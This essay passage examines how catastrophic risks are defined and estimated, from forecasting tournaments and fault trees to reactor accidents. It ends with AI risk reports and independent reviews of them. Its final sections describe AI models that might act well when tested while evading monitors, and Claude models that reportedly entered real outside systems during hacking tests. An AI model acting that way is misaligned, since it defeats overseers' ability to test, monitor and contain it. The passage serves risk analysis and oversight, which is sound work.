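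The money threshold makes the top level even easier to reach. A hundred billion dollars is only about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Equating it with a million deaths implies $100,000 per death, whereas California's SB 53 implies $20 million per victim. The scale also leaves a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", and a loss of $50 billion falls into it. Saeri and colleagues originally started the top level at $10 billion but raised it after a trial because some of the harms already cost more than that every year.

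Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts may have imagined different routes to the same threshold. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from false information at 12.8 per cent. One might have pictured a faked news report that wipes $100 billion off the markets, and another a campaign of lies that ends in a million deaths. If both answered 13 per cent, the average would look like agreement, although each might think the other's scenario absurd. They add that a permanent dictatorship may be closer in badness to 100 million deaths than to one million. The clarity test therefore has to cover the cause and the kind of harm as well as the amount.

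The answers also do not give the chance that at least one of the 18 catastrophes will happen, which nobody estimated. If each had a probability of exactly 10 per cent, that chance would be 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) with independent catastrophes, but only 10 per cent with catastrophes that always happened together. Saeri and colleagues think the outcomes are probably correlated, which would make 85 per cent too high.

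### When nobody can mark the answers

Forecasters normally learn from their scores. A common one is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives human extinction a probability of 10 per cent and humanity survives, she scores 0.1², or 0.01. If humanity goes extinct, her score should be 0.9², or 0.81, but nobody will be alive to calculate it. A colleague who gives extinction a probability of zero gets a perfect score whenever someone survives to calculate it, so the scoring rewards people for denying the risk, whatever they believe.

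Exact criteria can also miss what people care about, as the emergency planner's criteria missed a slow famine. The tournament's definition of catastrophe would exclude a famine that killed 15 per cent of humanity evenly over ten years, because only 7.5 per cent would die in any five-year period. A choice of criteria that looks harmless can also determine whether two groups seem to disagree.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares forecasts from people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. Their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century were about 20 percentage points apart. Both groups also estimated the chance that, within a thousand years, AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported well-being. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the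 worried group's was 40 per cent. Both the period and the list of harms had changed, so it isn't clear which brought the groups closer. But someone who saw only the answers to the first question would think the sceptics expected AI to turn out well.

### Asking about something sooner

One response to the scoring problem is to ask about earlier events that would make the catastrophe more or less likely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A question about next year is easy to score but may have little to do with extinction. They suggest arranging questions in a tree. Forecasters first estimate the chance of an early event *A*, such as AI passing a hard programming test by 2030. They then estimate the chance of the catastrophe *X* both if *A* happens and if it doesn't.

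A useful early event is one that would change people's minds and bring them closer together. The paper measures this by dividing the difference between the two average estimates of *X* by the typical spread of opinion within each branch:

evidence ratio = |mean *p*(*X* | *A*) − mean *p*(*X* | not *A*)| / average standard deviation.

Suppose forecasters on average give the catastrophe a 20 per cent chance if AI passes the test and a 5 per cent chance if it fails, with standard deviations of 10 and 5 percentage points respectively. The averages differ by 15 points and the mean standard deviation is 7.5, so the ratio is 2. (The full formula adds a small constant to the denominator.) If forecasters instead considered whether the Boston Red Sox win or lose the World Series, the ratio should be close to zero.

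The best questions balance how likely an event is against how much it would change people's estimates of extinction risk. A nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly increase fears of extinction, but it is so improbable that we will almost certainly learn nothing from a question about it. A naval skirmish is much likelier but would hardly change anyone's estimate.

The evidence for this approach is discouraging so far. In the study of worried and sceptical forecasters, one of the participants' best short-term questions was expected to narrow the 20-point gap between the two groups by only about one point, so both sides could watch the same events for several years and still mostly disagree. The 2022 tournament also found no link between short-run accuracy and long-run views. A government can still use short-term questions to detect a growing danger, but it can't yet use them to decide whose estimate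 of extinction to believe.

### Predicting other people's predictions

In another method, reciprocal scoring, organisers divide good forecasters into separate groups and score each person on how closely they predict another group's median answer. The scores are available as soon as everyone has answered, even if the question concerns the year 2100.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* that rewarding forecasters for predicting another group's answer can encourage honesty rather than conformity. If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and report what it finds, her best guess at its answer is her own best guess at the truth. Without that expectation, forecasters may be able to win without doing the work. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match.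 A serious calculation would give 500 million, but they can win just as easily if all three write zero. If everyone knows that at least one of them, say Anna, always does the calculation, the others have to do it too to win.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices less than a month ahead. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first could win money for being close to the actual results, the second for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third only by lottery. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. Rewarding people for matching the panel therefore worked about as well as rewarding them for matching the actual results, and clearly better than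 the lottery. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

This is good evidence about next month's oil price, but it depends on how accurate the panel is. The superforecasters on the panel were more accurate than any of the three groups on the main measure, so people who tried to predict the panel's answers were aiming close to the truth. For extinction, nobody knows which panel would be accurate. In their 2022 paper, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement between teams is "no guarantee of truth", because the teams may share misconceptions.

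For every question beyond 2030, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict others' answers. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for AI experts as a whole, though that top fifth was only five people. If people who are better at predicting others' answers are also better at predicting the future, the lower figure deserves more weight.

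Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar acknowledge a less flattering explanation for this. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so some of their advantage may come from knowing one another.

Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from reporting a danger that others have missed. Karger and colleagues recognise this, and recommend large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. This remedy works for a newspaper article in an obscure language, but not for an idea that hardly anyone would think of or take seriously. Before the fire at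 Browns Ferry, for example, an engineer who suspected that burning cable insulation could start a major reactor accident would have scored best by leaving it out of her forecast, because Rasmussen's team had not considered it.

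## Can scenarios and tests of parts define an outcome nobody has seen?

An engineer who suspected that burning cables could cause a reactor accident could have listed the steps from the first flame to the melted core and tested some of them, which would have been better than a forecasting contest. Engineers can burn a few metres of cable to see how far the flames spread, and disconnect a cable to see which pumps stop. Analysts call this approach decomposition. It helps to define a disaster as well as to estimate its probability, because "a severe reactor accident" becomes a stated series of failures with a stated result.

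### A small fault tree

The usual tool is the fault tree, the tree of failures that Weinberg distrusted. Suppose a reactor can overheat in two ways. Either the electricity grid fails and neither of two backup generators starts, or a cooling pipe breaks while the emergency pump is out of order.

| Route to overheating | Calculation | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grid fails, and so do both generators | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |
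| Pipe breaks, and the emergency pump fails | 0.001 × 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Either route | Sum of the two | 0.000011 |

The analyst multiplies the chances of the failures along each route, because all of them have to happen, and then adds the results for the routes, because any one is enough. (Adding double-counts the years in which both routes happen, but those are too rare to matter.) The total is about 1 in 91,000 a year. Nobody could measure that figure directly, but engineers can measure much of what goes into it, for example by starting a generator several thousand times and counting the failures.

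Suppose that both generators stand in the same basement, and that once in 1,000 years, on average, a flood cuts off the grid and disables both. The flood adds 0.001 to the total annual probability, raising it to about 1 in 990, 92 times the original figure. Testing the generators would not reveal this, because engineers test them in a dry basement. If the analyst leaves the flood out of the tree, adding a third generator in that basement appears to cut the total risk by a factor of ten, when it would actually cut it by 1 per cent.

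The correct rule for two failures, *A* and *B*, is

*p*(*A* and *B*) = *p*(*A*) × *p*(*B* | *A*),

where *p*(*B* | *A*) is the chance of *B* once *A* has happened. Multiplying the separate failure rates gives the same answer only if one failure doesn't make the other likelier. Less dramatic connections matter too. If one technician services both generators and sometimes makes the same mistake twice, the second might fail one time in ten when the first has failed. The first route in the table then becomes ten times as likely.

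An analyst who thinks of the flood can add it as a third route, and the sum will be correct again. The tree's result depends on having a complete list of causes, which is why Kaplan and Garrick wanted a line called "other" for the scenarios nobody had thought of.

### Rasmussen's study and Fukushima

In 1975, Norman Rasmussen's *Reactor Safety Study* used scenarios and tests of parts to define accidents nobody had seen in real reactors. According to *Science and Its Limits*, a sequence of failures might include a pump that doesn't start, a valve that doesn't close and an operator who confuses "on" with "off". Rasmussen's team estimated that the worst accident in the study would happen once in a billion reactor-years.

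The Lewis critique, an official review in 1978, could not put a bound on the uncertainty in such figures. Rasmussen argued that his estimate for a core melt, one in 20,000 reactor-years, might be wrong by about a factor of ten in either direction. The reviewers' caution was reasonable because, although a factor of ten may cover errors in the failure rates of pumps and valves, leaving out the flood made the imaginary reactor's total wrong by a factor of 92.

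In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. Their failures weren't independent, because the same wave reached all of them. If they had been independent, and each reactor had a one in 20,000 chance of melting down in a given year, the chance of all three melting down in the same year would have been one in 8 trillion.

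Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, report that governments have treated Fukushima and Chernobyl as "one-offs" with little bearing on other reactors or on experts' ability to assess them. Downer and Ramana argue that the accidents do bear on both, because catastrophic accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than official assessments predicted, whether Fukushima counts as one meltdown or three. The governments have a point, since each accident did have its own explanation, and engineers can fix the specific fault, for example by moving generators out of a basement that could flood. But the next accident will probably have its own explanation too, and if every accident is set aside as a special case, none can count as evidence against the assessment method.

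These probabilities also affect which disasters officials plan for. According to Downer and Ramana, the American regulator classes a disaster on Fukushima's scale as "hypothetical" rather than "credible" at the reactors it approves. American rules therefore require evacuation zones and stocks of medicine suited to minor leaks, but not to the worst ones. Kaplan and Garrick's list includes severe outcomes however unlikely they are, whereas the regulator excludes those with a low enough calculated probability. The calculated probability can be that low because analysts forgot to include a flood.

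### Testing the parts, then the whole

Häfele argued that engineers can test a reactor's parts separately, but need "a certain preconceived idea of the various interactions" to say anything about the whole plant. If that idea leaves out the shared basement, perfect results for every part will support a false conclusion. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws a similar point from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, minor failures can combine into a catastrophe even when each part appears to work as intended.

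Häfele also argued that results become less general as tests move from parts to larger units and eventually to the whole plant. The result of a full-scale test depends on particular welds, that day's temperature and many other conditions that will never occur together again, so a successful test shows only that "a given device functioned at a particular time and place". He called such tests "happenings". He recalled a debate over Borax-type reactor tests, named after American experiments in which engineers deliberately let a small reactor run out of control. Critics had argued that the results would support almost no general conclusions.

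Häfele is right that a single success shows little. A plant with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster will pass a single test 99 times out of 100. But engineers can also fill the plant with instruments and compare the temperatures and pressures with those their theory predicted. If the theory is wrong about how the parts interact, some readings will probably differ from the predictions even if nothing breaks. Häfele accepted that only extensive instruments could justify such an expensive test, but he thought of the readings as facts about one device, when they are also evidence about the theory that engineers will use to design the next one.

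Tests of AI models have similar limits. In June 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities (METR 2026). The model occasionally misread subtle instructions, but it solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set the limit without more hard tasks. An argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe depends on such an upper limit, and success on the available tasks establishes only a lower one.

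A partial test may also be less contained than the people running it think. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, so the testers were wrong about how the parts interacted.

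### Stories for underwriters

A fault tree needs a list of failures, which may not exist for a new technology. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to build one for AI. They sort events into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. One team writes a detailed scenario, which moves an event from the third group into the second. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely the scenario is and how much it would cost. An agency combines their estimates with the record of real events, publishes the result and orders another scenario.

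The idea comes from an exercise that the American government already sets for insurers. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 and releases radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres. No such attack has ever happened, but insurers had to estimate the property damage, the losses from interrupted business and the medical costs of people at work nearby.

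The scenario does well on the clarity test because Howard's clairvoyant would know exactly what to look for. It is a clear example of a catastrophe, but it is too exact to be a definition. The chance of that bomb at that corner at that hour is practically zero, and a bomb one street away at noon would be just as bad. An underwriter who has to give a probability must decide which variations count, and a colleague who decides differently will give a different figure.

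Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model. Let *λ* be the yearly frequency of the imagined events, *ξ* their average cost, and *π* the share of this risk that an analyst would allow for without any organised speculation. Her estimate of the yearly loss is then too low by

(1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ*.

If the events happen once a century and cost $50 billion each, and she counts only a fifth of the risk, her estimate is $400 million a year too low.

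This holds only if the underwriters are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues admit that there is "no reality check" on the estimated cost of a disaster that hasn't happened. They allow for errors in the estimate but assume that these average out to zero. Suppose the underwriters expect the disaster once a century when its true frequency is once in 10,000 years. The true expected loss is $5 million a year, but they estimate $500 million. An analyst who had never heard of the scenario would leave it out and be wrong by $5 million a year, while one who trusted the underwriters would be wrong by $495 million.

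Carpenter and colleagues address exaggerated fears by keeping the underwriters separate from the scenario writers, so that the underwriters can give a frightening story a low probability. This is sensible as long as the underwriters are the calmer group. Nobody has yet tested the full procedure on AI, and Carpenter and colleagues say that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useful. They also warn that criminals could learn from published scenarios. An AI system with harmful aims could learn which actions people were watching for and choose another.

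A vivid scenario can mislead even careful readers, because each added detail makes it easier to picture and believe but less probable. If a story has five steps, and each has an even chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole story has a probability of about 3 per cent. Readers who find every step plausible may think the ending is far more likely than that. They may also make the opposite mistake and think that preventing one step prevents the disaster. For example, guarding every street corner in Atlanta would stop this bomb but not one in Chicago.

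### Hazard, event and consequence

Chin also describes disasters as chains of events but does not estimate probabilities. Each chain runs from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For AI-assisted weapons, the hazard is a model that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the event is the weapon's release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin covers five other risks in the same way, including cyberattacks and a gradual loss of control over AI.

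When people say that something has crossed a catastrophic threshold, they may mean a threshold for the hazard, such as an AI company's capability threshold, or one for the consequence, such as the 50 deaths or injuries in California's SB 53.

Chin also classifies each risk along seven dimensions: whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI causes it by succeeding or failing at something, whether humans or AI systems are responsible, whether one agent or several are involved, whether the causes form a simple chain or feed back on one another, whether outsiders suffer, and whether the harm is direct or follows from an earlier harm. A death toll includes none of this information. A terrorist attack and cascading failures in global supply chains might kill the same number of people, but a government would need quite different measures to prevent them.

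Assigning the labels still requires judgement. Chin classifies the weapons risk as one whose effects fall mainly on those directly involved in the activity, although most victims of a released pathogen would be strangers to the person who made it. The evidence for the chains is earlier research, example scenarios and historical parallels. This evidence can show that a route to disaster is coherent, but not how often events would follow it.

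### Debate instead of trial and error

Häfele thought that repeated rounds of formal debate could replace trial and error. His model was the American procedure for licensing nuclear power stations. As a reactor designer, he had tried to settle safety questions in advance by thinking hard and by consulting members of the licensing bodies one at a time, but neither worked well enough. He found that a design got the analysis it needed only when its engineers had to answer their opponents formally, before a body with full responsibility for the decision. Deadlines made people commit themselves, and the details of a particular plant kept the argument concrete. After several rounds, people who had disagreed widely at the start usually moved closer to agreement.

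Reviewing a design on paper resembles trial and error in that critics find a weakness, the designers change the plan, and the critics examine it again. But critics can find only the weaknesses they think of, whereas testing a machine can also reveal failures nobody expected. For example, the Browns Ferry nuclear plant already had its operating licence when a candle set fire to its cables.

People may also stop arguing for reasons that have nothing to do with the evidence. After Fukushima, the state of Vermont wanted to close Vermont Yankee, an ageing reactor of similar design. Downer and Ramana describe how the operator went to court, and how in 2013 an appeals court ruled that the federal regulator was the sole authority on reactor safety. This settled who could decide the question, but gave Vermont no new reason to think the reactor was safe. (The operator later closed it because it was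 losing money.)

### METR and Anthropic

A debate like Häfele's has begun in AI. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misalignment in the company's models contributing to a catastrophe. Misalignment here means AI models acting on aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR.

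Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. Others are that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. The seventh is that "Threat modeling is sufficient", which is like saying that a fault tree has no important branch missing. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low.

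On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, though only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

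The fault tree helps explain why the grounds for the verdict matter as much as the verdict. Limited ability, good training and careful monitoring may not be independent protections, so multiplying their chances of failure could understate the risk. A model with strong covert capabilities might behave well whenever it noticed a test, and might also avoid the monitors. All three protections would then fail together, like generators in one basement. METR's agreement depends mostly on limited ability, the protection that each new model is likely to weaken.

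The reviewers' doubt about detecting a higher risk also limits how much their agreement should reassure anyone. Suppose a reader is 80 per cent confident that the risk is low. If reviewers would agree with the company 90 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 60 per cent of the time when it is high, their agreement should raise her confidence only to 86 per cent.

Debate of this kind can correct an overstated argument. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) published one review of the original text and another that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes. This resembles the repeated rounds that Häfele had in mind.

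A debate helps less when the evidence is unclear. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the reasoning themselves, which they could do in a public licensing hearing.

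METR also lacks a licensing body's power to refuse permission. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions, so there is little sign that the veto softened this particular review. Gyges's complaint about authority is harder to answer, because METR can call a report inadequate but can't stop the company from releasing a model.

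Outside review sometimes turns up a fact that nobody was arguing about. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' tests and found three of the four break-ins. It found the records of the fourth in August, while gathering material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

That fourth break-in happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A few weeks later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the same model and agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. The break-in was relevant evidence, but it was missing from the debate because Anthropic had not yet found it. It didn't contradict METR's statement, since it occurred during a test rather than in public use.
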